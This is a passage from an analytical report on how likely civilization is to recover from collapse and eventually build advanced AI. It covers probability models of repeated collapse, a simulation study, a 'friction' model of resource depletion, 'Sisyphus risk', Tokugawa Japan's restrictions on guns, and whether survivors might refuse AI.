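| Rodriguez | Hunting and gathering, with books and ruins | An industrial revolution | Past wait divided by guessed speed-ups, then a race with extinction | 100–3,700 years, or 1,000–33,000 if Britain was lucky; 97–99.99% likely |
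| Rodriguez, interviewed by Wiblin and Harris | A collapse that ends industry and perhaps farming | Roughly today's technology | Informal judgement | A couple of thousand years at most |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | A modern developed country | Typical lengths of past transitions, added up | 3,400–8,500 years, if it happens |
| MacAskill | Eight million survivors | Today's technology | Judgement | Well over 95% likely, with no date |
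| Belfield | A worldwide collapse | Recovery, not defined further | Summary of his own chapter | Failure unlikely but possible |
| A Happier World | 80 million survivors | Today's civilization | Summary of MacAskill's chapter | Likely, but could take centuries |

Five of the six rows come from a small group of people. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's draft, and she relied heavily on his book and on conversations with him and Belfield. MacAskill advised her on the wider project. The video retells a chapter of MacAskill's book, and in the interview Rodriguez describes her own research. These people may well be right, but they have read much of the same evidence and discussed it with one another.

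Suppose a reader starts with even odds that recovery is likely, and treats a careful assessment as three-to-one evidence that it is. Four independent assessments would bring the odds to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%.

Jehn adds more new evidence, because Rodriguez doesn't use the radiocarbon dates or the Seshat scores. But this evidence covers only the steps up to a preindustrial society. For the step from there to industry, Jehn relies on the same industrial revolution as everyone else, and no source describes a whole society that lost its industry and rebuilt it without outside help.

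## What happens if civilization collapses more than once

Most estimates of recovery stop once survivors have regained their old technology. By then the survivors would also have nuclear weapons again, and perhaps the ability to engineer diseases, so they could destroy their civilization a second time. The next survivors would start with less coal near the surface and probably less usable scrap metal. The chance that anyone ever builds advanced AI therefore depends on every recovery attempt, not just the first.

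### Adding up the attempts

Suppose an attempt can end in one of three ways. With probability a, people build advanced AI. With probability d, they fail permanently, because they die out or never recover. Otherwise, with probability 1 − a − d, their civilization collapses, survivors rebuild it, and another attempt begins.

If the odds are the same every time, people starting a second attempt have the same chance of eventually building advanced AI as people starting the first. Call that chance E. They can succeed on this attempt, or they can collapse, recover and succeed later, so

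E = a + (1 − a − d) × E

Collecting the E terms gives (a + d) × E = a, and therefore

E = a ÷ (a + d)

If a is 0.7 and d is 0.05, E is 0.7 ÷ 0.75, or 93%. The first attempt contributes 70 percentage points of this, the second 17.5 and the third about 4.

The chance of collapsing and recovering no longer appears in the formula. If a were 0.07 and d were 0.005, the chance of eventually reaching advanced AI would still be 93%, but it would take about 13 attempts on average to reach either outcome, instead of 1.3. If each recovery took 640 years, the middle of Rodriguez's range, the extra collapses would add nearly 8,000 years. Repeated collapse with unchanging odds can therefore delay advanced AI for a very long time, but people are likely to fail for good only if d is large compared with a.

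This also means a high chance of recovering from each collapse may not be enough to make advanced AI likely. Suppose survivors recover from 97% of collapses. If 30% of attempts end in collapse, the eventual chance of advanced AI is about 99%. If 99% of attempts end in collapse, a is 0.01 and d is 0.99 × 0.03, or about 0.03, so the eventual chance is only about 25%.

The odds probably wouldn't stay the same. In the next example, a falls by 0.1 and d rises by 0.05 with each attempt.

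| Attempt | a | d | Chance of getting this far | Chance that this attempt produces advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| All later attempts | Falling to 0 | Rising | 1% | 0.4% |

The total is about 90%, only slightly below 93%. But most of it comes from the first attempt, before anything has collapsed, so the second-attempt figures better show how a collapse would affect the prospects for AI. People starting the second attempt would have an 81% chance. If a halved and d doubled each time, their chance would be only 48%, though the total would still be 82%.

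Even with no loss of resources, a could be lower the second time. People have already survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, and a rebuilt civilization would have to get through that period again. If the risk of collapse were 0.3% a year, it would have about a 22% chance of collapsing in that time. If slower progress stretched the period to 200 years, the chance would be 45%.

### What one collapse says about the next

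A collapse would also be evidence that civilizations like ours are fragile. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill gives an example in which someone thinks there is about a 5% chance of collapse in the century after a civilization reaches today's technology. This person is really unsure between two views. They give 90% credence to the view that the risk is 1%, and 10% to the view that it is 40%:

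0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4.9%

Then civilization collapses. That was 40 times as likely on the pessimistic view, so the person should now give it much more credence:

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ 0.049 ≈ 82%

The optimistic view keeps the other 18%. If survivors rebuild to today's level, the chance of another collapse in the following century is

0.18 × 0.01 + 0.82 × 0.4 ≈ 33%

After one collapse, the expected risk of another rises from about 5% to 33%, even though the rebuilt civilization may be no more dangerous than the old one.

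MacAskill warns that the change would be smaller with more realistic starting beliefs. The jump is so big because the example has only two views, and they are very far apart. If someone's 5% estimate instead carried about as much weight as observing one collapse in 20 centuries, another collapse in the next century would raise the estimate to two in 21, or about 9.5%.

Even the larger jump raises the chance that advanced AI is never built by only a few percentage points. Suppose a civilization that gets through the dangerous century always builds advanced AI, and survivors fail to recover from a tenth of collapses. The formula then gives a 99.9% chance that advanced AI is eventually built on the optimistic view and a 94% chance on the pessimistic one. Weighted by the person's credences, the chance is about 99% before the first collapse and about 95% after people have recovered from it. It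 would fall much further if the collapse showed that recovery was harder than expected.

### Ten simulated futures

In April 2026, Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis published a computer simulation of repeated collapse in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They partly wanted to know how much of the time other civilizations might be detectable from Earth, but they applied the model to ten possible futures for our own civilization.

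Each run lasts 1,000 years. Every year, the civilization's technology rises by a fixed amount and it uses up a fixed amount of its resources. It collapses if its resources run out or a random shock strikes. A collapse destroys part of its technology and leaves it inactive for a set number of years. It then gets back a set share of its original resources and starts again. A civilization counts as active while it has any resources left.

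The researchers ran each future 200 times, with small random changes to most of the inputs. The table shows the main inputs for five of the futures, and how much of the time each civilization was active.

| Future | Starting resources | Used each year | Yearly chance of a shock | Years inactive after a collapse | Resources regained | Time active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 38% |
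| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 60 | 20% | 57% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 20 | 80% | 99% |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Two never collapsed, because they were modeled with no shocks and no resource use. The tenth, Transhumanism, avoided collapse in about two thirds of runs.

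Blanco and colleagues then varied the inputs one at a time. In most of the collapse-prone futures, the results depended most on how fast people used resources and what share they recovered after a collapse. The exception was a high-technology future called Sword of Damocles, in which the yearly chance of a shock mattered most. In some cases, a small change in resources made a large difference to the time spent active.

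Simple arithmetic reproduces the lowest result. In Living with the Land, 600 units of resources last 240 years at 2.5 a year. After each collapse, the civilization is inactive for 100 years and then gets back 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years, it is active for 240 years plus six stretches of 24, or 384 years. The published 38% therefore follows almost directly from the inputs, and so does the importance of resources, since they determine how long each active stretch lasts.

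The researchers say that the inputs describing collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They chose values to suit each story, assuming, for instance, that a society ruled by one person recovers fairly quickly. Recovery takes no more than about a century in any of their futures, while most estimates of recovery after a deep collapse run from centuries to millennia. If the civilization in Living with the Land took 640 years to recover, it would be active about 26% of the time.

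The rules of Blanco and colleagues' simulation make every civilization active again after a set delay, so the simulation cannot be used to test whether a collapse might be permanent. Each recovery also restores the same amount of resources, however many collapses came before.

A civilization can also be active without having computers. In Living with the Land, each collapse destroys 80% of technology, and 24 years of growth isn't enough to make up the loss. By the final centuries, technology stays below a fifth of its starting level. The civilization keeps becoming active again, but it hasn't recovered by this report's definition. The share of technology that survives a collapse is one of the most important inputs for questions about AI, but varying it had almost no effect on the published results because technology doesn't affect resources in the model.

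### Apples on the low branches

Arepo (2025), who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* that each attempt to rebuild would be harder than the last. The paper imagines people who live on the fruit of one very tall apple tree. They pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose the ladders, they have to start again with no apples left on the low branches.

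The apples stand for fossil fuels, uranium, phosphorus, metal ores, fertile soil and a stable climate. Using fossil fuels and uranium destroys them. Phosphorus and copper survive use, but people scatter them so thinly that they become expensive to collect.

In Arepo's model, a civilization enters a dangerous period when it first becomes able to cause its own collapse, as ours did around 1945. It succeeds if it lasts until people can settle other star systems. That is a much more demanding goal than building advanced AI. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the period lasts N years, the chance of getting through is

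(1 − r)^N

Each new civilization takes longer than the last by a factor f, which Arepo calls friction. For the k-th civilization, the chance is

(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

With a friction of 4, the second civilization is in danger for four times as long as the first, and the third for 16 times as long.

Arepo tries dangerous periods lasting 120, 155 and 360 years. The shortest is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony would take, a method Arepo acknowledges is unscientific. Arepo gets yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.3% by adding up published guesses about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

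Arepo bases a third figure, 1.6% a year, on Cold War near misses. The estimate combines a one-in-three chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a 30% chance that officers on a Soviet submarine would have launched a nuclear weapon during that crisis, and a one-in-four chance that a later false alarm would have led to a Soviet strike. Together, these imply only a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war, or a risk of about 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to cover other dangers. But one launch might not have started a full-scale war, and a full-scale war might not have ended civilization everywhere, so 1.6% seems too high for the risk of collapse.

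The table gives the results for a 120-year dangerous period. The first civilization is ours, with 80 of the 120 years already behind it.

| Yearly risk | Our civilization | Second, friction 1.4 | Second, friction 4 | Second, friction 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

(The essay has 87% where the formula gives 89%.) In the first row, a friction of 16 cuts the chance of success from 96% to 15%, so Arepo counts the collapse as 84% as bad as extinction. The essay concludes that people who care about the far future should try to prevent catastrophes that leave survivors almost as urgently as they try to prevent extinction.

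That comparison leaves out the third civilization and all later ones. These extra attempts help much more if each is only slightly harder than the last. If the yearly risk is 0.1% and people recover from every collapse, later attempts would raise the eventual chance from 84% to over 99% with a friction of 1.4, but only from 62% to about 67% with a friction of 4.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on friction, which Arepo admits is extremely hard to estimate. A friction of 16 would stretch the 81 years since 1945 to about 1,300 years. Arepo suggests that this could happen if people had to get most of their energy from solar panels no better than today's, or if shortages of energy, fertilizer and minerals made one another worse. Such a long delay seems implausible for people who had already rebuilt 1940s industry and had books about later technology. If rebuilding the chip industry takes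 50 to 200 years, compared with 73 the first time, friction at that stage is between about 0.7 and 2.7.

Suppose that, without a collapse, advanced AI would arrive about 90 years after the first nuclear weapons. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, a rebuilt civilization would have an 83% chance of reaching it if friction were 0.7, and a 48% chance if friction were 2.7. Both chances are far more hopeful than the essay's worst cases. However, they apply only to survivors who have regained the industry of the 1940s, and a third or fourth civilization might face more friction.

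### Replies to the fruit-picking argument

A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* said that later civilizations would inherit technology as well as shortages. Coal helped us industrialize, but electricity from solar panels now costs less than electricity from coal, so people who remembered how to make the panels might not need coal. This is a good point about the later stages of recovery, but at the start survivors couldn't yet make the panels.

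Arepo replies to this kind of objection that old materials and knowledge are a windfall that can't make up for rebuilding getting harder after every collapse. The essay suggests that much of the refined metal could rust away within about 500 years, and that recycling uses up the rest. If each melting loses 5% of the metal, about half is gone after 13 rounds, or 130 years if people recycle it every decade.

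Most of that lost metal ends up in slag, which people can process again, though this takes more energy. The first survivors would probably benefit a lot from centuries' worth of scrap. Arepo is more convincing about a third or fourth civilization, which might have to rely on what the second had left behind.

Another commenter thought the apple tree illustrated the wrong problem. Once people have rebuilt the tall ladders, they can reach the high branches again, so bare lower branches make recovery harder but shouldn't make the period afterwards more dangerous. Arepo accepted this flaw in the story, but the equation doesn't depend on the story, because shortages could still slow people down after they regained nuclear weapons.

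That would be dangerous only if the yearly risk stayed the same, and it might not. A third reader suggested that scarcity could force a society to live more sustainably, which might lower the risk. But scarcity could just as easily cause wars over what was left. Arepo treats risk and friction as independent for simplicity.

The essay also quotes MacAskill's estimate that the chance of recovery would fall from at least 95% to less than 90% if the easily reached fossil fuels were gone. By those figures, depletion at least doubles the chance that civilization never recovers from a collapse. Arepo thinks even this estimate understates the problem, because it covers only recovery, not what comes after.

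### Losing advanced AI and building it again

The discussion so far has been about attempts that end once someone builds advanced AI. MacAskill has written separately about the possibility that people build superintelligent AI and survive, but then lose it in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that sets technology back by a century or more. Their descendants would have to develop it again and face the same danger of losing control of it. He calls this added danger "Sisyphus risk".

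In his simplest model, p is the chance of an existential catastrophe on the way to lasting safety, and q is the chance of such a setback if people avoid one. With a single setback and the same danger the second time, the total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p

He takes p to be 17%, from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk over a century, and supposes that q is 10%. The second run then adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points. If setbacks can happen repeatedly, the total becomes

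p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × q)

This adapts the repeated-attempt formula to calculate the chance of failing to reach lasting safety, rather than the chance of reaching advanced AI. With the same figures, it gives 18.5%.

The added risk is small overall but large for some dangers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there were also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI caused a setback, and a 10% chance of disaster on the next attempt, that would add 0.5 percentage points, making the danger from nuclear war about six times Ord's figure.

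Some readers thought a 10% chance of a setback was too high. AI systems and robots can't catch diseases or starve, and a few surviving machines could preserve expertise in almost every field. If these machines could also maintain their own chips and power supply, a pandemic that killed most people might not end advanced AI. MacAskill doubts that AI would provide this protection quickly, because several rival countries might control powerful AI and use it to make new weapons before anyone had good defences.

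Another reader pointed out that people don't have to take every risk again. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, only the first toss is a gamble, because it shows how every later toss will land. If advanced AI is either easy or very hard to control, and nobody yet knows which, people who controlled it once could probably do so again. Nuclear war and pandemics are more like an ordinary coin, which can land differently every time. MacAskill agreed, and said this made pandemics relatively more important.

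The second attempt would also depend on what people remembered. MacAskill expects most knowledge of how to control AI to disappear, since few people have it and most of it is on disks that would fail. A reader replied that methods for making AI capable overlap with those for controlling it, so anyone who rediscovered how to make AI capable would probably also find much of how to control it. Another reader expected people to work hard to recover old files once they knew that an earlier civilization had built advanced AI. That could bring advanced AI back sooner and leave less time to learn how to control it.

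MacAskill thinks the next attempt at advanced AI would probably be more dangerous, because he believes today's society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls that "a low bar". If the risk were 5% this time and 20% the next, a 10% chance of a setback would add about two percentage points to the total risk, or 40% of the original 5%.

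## Tokugawa Japan's guns: would a rebuilt civilization choose differently?

The estimates of recovery assume that people who could rebuild would want to. But survivors might blame industry for the collapse and refuse to restore it, or they might rebuild industry and refuse only advanced AI. They might also build AI later than we would have, under governments and moral ideas unlike ours. Either refusal would mean "never" only if it lasted until humanity ended.

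People who think a society can reject a powerful technology often cite Japan, which, according to a popular account, gave up guns for more than 200 years.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese travellers brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a historian's review of Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, reports that a single army could field 10,000 men with guns by 1575. About 20 years later, the Japanese landed as many as 40,000 gunners in Korea.

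Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, had trained for years with swords and bows and resented peasants who could kill them after a little practice with a gun. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers from 1603, made gunmaking a state monopoly and allowed very little of it. In Perrin's account, people hardly used guns between a rebellion in 1637 and the arrival of American warships in 1853. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

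Perrin concluded from the story that people are "less the passive victims of their own knowledge and skills" than most Westerners suppose, a claim quoted in The New York Review of Books. He also hoped Japan could be a model for controlling nuclear weapons, according to a text published by the Nippon Foundation.

Historians of Japan have largely rejected Perrin's account. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) collects their evidence that villagers owned guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, compared with the local samurai's 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households shared 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the 1637 rebellion, one lord took 324 guns from surviving rebels, but he lost his post and his successor gave even those guns back. Japan probably had 150,000 to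 200,000 guns in total.

However, the gunsmiths of Sakai, near Osaka, went from making nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to no more than about 500 a year by 1700. Flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, yet the Japanese went on using matchlocks for another two centuries. Neither villagers nor warriors had much reason to want a better gun. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns turned from weapons of war into farm tools for villagers and marks of rank for warriors.

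So Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. That makes the case less dramatic than Perrin thought, but more relevant to AI, because a society that kept its computers but stopped improving them might never build advanced AI.

### Peace, hostages and Commodore Perry

The Tokugawa could hold back guns because they had already won the civil war. They made each regional lord travel regularly to their capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and keep his wife and heir there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns headed into the city. At Kunitomo, a leading gunmaking town, the government paid gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made any guns, so they wouldn't need other customers.

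Ordinary people also had less need to fight. Enomoto writes that villagers could increasingly leave their security to the lords. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Later, lords and villagers seem to have reached an unwritten understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesters sometimes brought guns but fired them as signals. Much of Japan's restraint was therefore in how people used the guns they still had.

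Some lords still cheated under these conditions. The lord of Sendai, in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a Japanese government history from MLIT.

Foreign powers left Japan alone for two centuries, partly because it was far away and allowed little trade. That ended in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and Japan's rulers saw that they couldn't defend the country. The government had to let the lords rearm, though it knew some were barely loyal. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2023) argues that new weapons and army reforms then helped speed the government's fall, which came within 15 years of Perry's arrival.

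Watt doubted that a closed feudal country in a long peace could show that people control technology in general. That seems right. Japan's restraint worked while no outsider had both better weapons and a reason to use them. A worldwide refusal might last longer because there would be no outsiders. But every society would have to take part, and any that dropped out could develop better weapons and threaten the others with them, as Perry threatened Japan.

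### Could everyone refuse industry?

Rodriguez thinks survivors would be very unlikely to reject industry for long, so she guessed that hostility to technology would slow recovery by at most about a tenth. Some steps in her argument are stronger than others.

For industry not to return, every group of survivors would have to reject it. Suppose there are 20 separate societies, and each has a 90% chance of rejecting industry. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 reject it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A shared religion or memory of the collapse would raise that figure. But one industrial society would have cheaper cloth, better tools and far better weapons than its neighbours, who would have to copy it or risk conquest. This competitive pressure is the strongest part of her argument. The main exception is a collapse so deep that everyone left alive belongs to one society.

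Rodriguez also argues that people can usually find a substitute for whatever they ban. Nearly all countries accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people, so weapons makers developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Survivors who blamed fossil fuels for the collapse could ban coal and still build factories that ran on charcoal and water power. To be sure of preventing industry, they would have to reject almost all new technology, including pumps and medicines that would save their children's lives. It's hard to imagine people doing that for long, although a religion that distrusted machines in general wouldn't need a separate rule for each one.

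It would also be hard for anyone to force the rest of the world to comply. Rodriguez thinks worldwide coercion would take advanced weapons and surveillance. The Tokugawa managed with hostages, roadblocks and village registers, but they governed islands smaller than California and still missed the gun works at Sendai. A world government whose officials travelled by horse would miss much more. Rulers could keep modern weapons for themselves, but then the rulers would have industry.

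Finally, the refusal would have to last. Rodriguez doubts that people everywhere would turn down the benefits of technology for centuries, let alone until a natural disaster wiped them out. Some prohibitions do last a long time. Observant Jews have avoided pork for well over 2,000 years, but their neighbours gained no military advantage by eating it. The Amish have refused to own cars for about a century, but they live in countries where other people run the hospitals and the army.

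One reason Rodriguez gives for why she might be wrong is that norms against technology could be "much stickier" than she imagines. That worry seems small for industry, because even a norm that was very sticky in most places would not prevent industrialization if it failed once.

### Refusing only AI

A society that refused only advanced AI would give up much less than one that rejected industry, because it could keep its tractors, antibiotics and electric light. It could also watch for forbidden AI projects using aircraft, radio and satellites, which a world without industry would lack, so one of Rodriguez's objections would not apply.

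People would be more likely to refuse AI if they blamed it for the collapse. If advanced AI had caused the disaster, people would already have built it once, and the question would be whether they would build it again. But a weaker system could also do great harm, for instance by helping someone design a disease. Survivors might then disagree about whether to blame the AI, the person who used it, or the country that person came from.

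Horror at the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped keep any country from using a nuclear weapon in war again, but it did not stop nine more countries from building them. A taboo on AI that arose from a disaster might also fail to stop governments from building it, because a government could tell itself that it was building AI only in case its rivals did.

The memory would also fade. If recovery took 640 years, well within Rodriguez's range of 100 to 3,700, the people who could build AI again would be about as far from the collapse as we are from the Black Death. We still read about the plague, but it has little influence on how we live. People who heard stories about a machine that destroyed the old world would also learn that such a machine was possible and very powerful, and some would want one for that reason.

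AI would be easier to refuse than most technologies in one respect, because it needs advanced chips that only a few factories make. Gene editing lacks this constraint. In the afterword that Watt describes, Perrin argued against the belief that people would inevitably alter DNA once they could. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, though most scientists in the field opposed using the method that way. He needed only a small team and a fertility clinic's help, whereas nobody could build a modern chip factory so discreetly.

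The advantage would shrink as ordinary computers improved. Training a large model would take hundreds of thousands of chips from about 2008, which inspectors could hardly miss. About 1,000 chips like the Nvidia A100 could do it in ten years, using roughly half a megawatt, about as much as a small factory. People would want those chips for games, films and weather forecasts whether or not they wanted AI. A lasting ban might therefore have to stop ordinary chips from improving, much as Japan's gunsmiths stayed with the matchlock, and people would have to give up much more than AI.

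People would also have to agree on what the ban covered. Software that sorts mail or spots tumours isn't advanced AI, but each improvement can bring it a little closer, and some people would argue that each one was harmless.

How long would a refusal have to last to produce "never"? The formula for the race between recovery and extinction can be adapted to this question. If a worldwide refusal lasts L years on average, and humanity would last E years on average, the chance that humanity ends first is

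L ÷ (L + E)

assuming that both have a constant yearly chance of ending, and that people build AI soon after the refusal ends.

| Average length of the refusal | Humanity lasts 10,000 years on average | Humanity lasts 870,000 years on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 2% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 years | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20,000 years | 67% | 2% |

Japan's restraint lasted about 200 years, and few institutions have lasted 2,000. If natural disasters were the only danger, a refusal of AI that lasted as long as either would almost certainly end before humanity did. But a society that rejected AI and kept nuclear weapons might not survive nearly as long, and the 10,000-year column shows a real chance that it would never build AI. The cause would be both its refusal and its destroying itself before the refusal ended.

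These figures apply only if every society refuses in the first place. If the chance of that were 5%, even the 17% figure would add less than one percentage point to the chance of "never". But assuming a constant yearly risk may be misleading, because a world government that used modern surveillance to enforce the ban might become harder to overthrow over time. That is the most plausible way for a refusal to become permanent, and it would require technology close to our own.

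### How similar would the second civilization be?

If most refusals end, most civilizations that recover fully will eventually build AI. They might differ from ours in who controls it and what they want from it.

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari discussed how closely a recovered civilization would resemble one that had never collapsed. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) summarizes the talk. Like Baum and colleagues, Jebari is less confident that industry would return than that farming would, because industry arose independently only once. He adds that China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients for industrialization, such as capital-intensive manufacturing, so Britain's success may have been a "lucky shot".

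The same reasoning applies to institutions. States, taxes and writing each arose in several places that had little or no contact, so they would very likely return. But national elections in which nearly every adult can vote spread around the world within about a century. As with industry, countries copied one another so quickly that nobody can tell how many would have developed them independently.

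In the comments on Jebari's talk, David Manheim argues that people can't do much to change the order in which they develop technologies, because they need good metals to make machines and large industries to make good metals. He also expects markets and some form of democracy to return, since centuries of thought have produced no clearly better alternative. But he has low confidence in these views, and he is even less sure about moral attitudes such as concern for foreigners.

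MichaelA is more doubtful about democracy. The best form of government for a country may depend on how its neighbours are governed. If most countries came out of a collapse with working factories and Soviet-style governments, a few democracies might have no one to trade with, and the other governments might unite against them. Democracy has spread in a world of monarchies, but we have never seen it start in a world where every government is a modern dictatorship.

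Manheim raises another problem that seems more serious. Markets are good at discovering what to make next, but a dictatorship may be better at pushing towards a goal that everyone can already see. Survivors would have such a goal, because books and ruins would show them steel mills, aircraft and computers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, cites a related idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that a government that exploits most of its people can still produce growth, but only while its economy is well behind the most advanced technology. A recovering civilization would be behind its own ancestors for centuries, so oppressive governments could do well for much longer than they did the first time.

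East Germany's failed memory chip is a reason for some doubt, since its planners knew exactly what they wanted to copy. Central control may work better for steel than for chips. If so, a dictatorship might have to relax its control before it could build advanced AI, but it could also try giving more freedom only to its engineers.

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill uses slavery to argue that moral progress could have gone differently. Slavery was common for most of recorded history, and Britain abolished it while its plantations were still making money. A small group of Quakers did much to start the campaign for abolition, and MacAskill thinks that without such campaigners, slavery might have survived widely into the industrial age. Nazi Germany ran much of its war industry on forced labour, so factories and slavery can exist together. But survivors of a collapse would inherit the arguments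 against slavery in their libraries, and most would start out believing that it is wrong, though a few hard centuries could change what their descendants believed.

### Would people handle AI better the second time?

The hopeful view is that a collapse would make people more careful. They would know that a civilization like theirs had failed, and could read how it happened. They would also have more time to prepare. We had about 75 years between the first serious discussions of machine intelligence and today's models. People who found our books could know about advanced AI for several centuries before they could make the chips, and use that time to decide who should control it.

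People rarely spend centuries preparing for anything, though, and a town short of grain has more urgent problems. Most of today's AI safety research might also be lost by the time anyone needed it.

Tomasik considers whether a catastrophe would make later politics more cooperative. Shared danger can unite people. In a 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp made peace when they faced problems they could solve only together. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another war like it. Tomasik also mentions that survivors would have less oil, and that some researchers think oil wealth helps dictators stay in power, though others find no such effect.

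On balance, he expects a catastrophe to make cooperation harder. Disasters that kill millions can lead to wars, and wars often lead to more wars, as the First World War helped bring about the Second. Frightened people also care less about strangers.

War tends to speed up weapons research and make governments willing to take risks. The United States employed more than 130,000 people to build the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Pakistan began its own nuclear weapons programme after losing a war to India in 1971. Tomasik fears that hostile countries would also race to build advanced AI, accepting dangers they would avoid if they trusted each other. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he calls a catastrophe that sets civilization far back a "roll of the dice". He thinks today's world is unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, so such a setback would be more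 likely to make things worse than better.

He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought that changes of this kind, including a loss of liberal values, might matter at least as much as the chance that a nuclear war kills everyone. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft worried that worse values could then get "locked into AI". A government with advanced AI might be able to watch everyone and put down any revolt, so its rulers' beliefs at the time could persist for very long.

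Tomasik's examples are wars that led to a weapon within a few years, and most of the recovery times discussed so far are much longer. If advanced AI came back 600 years after a collapse, the hatreds the collapse caused would probably be gone, and politics would depend mostly on what had happened since. His argument fits a milder catastrophe much better. Suppose a war destroyed the chip factories and killed a billion people, but left several governments, their armies and most of their engineers. Those governments might be able to build advanced AI within 50 years. People who remembered the war would still be in charge, and each side would have good reason to fear what the other was building.
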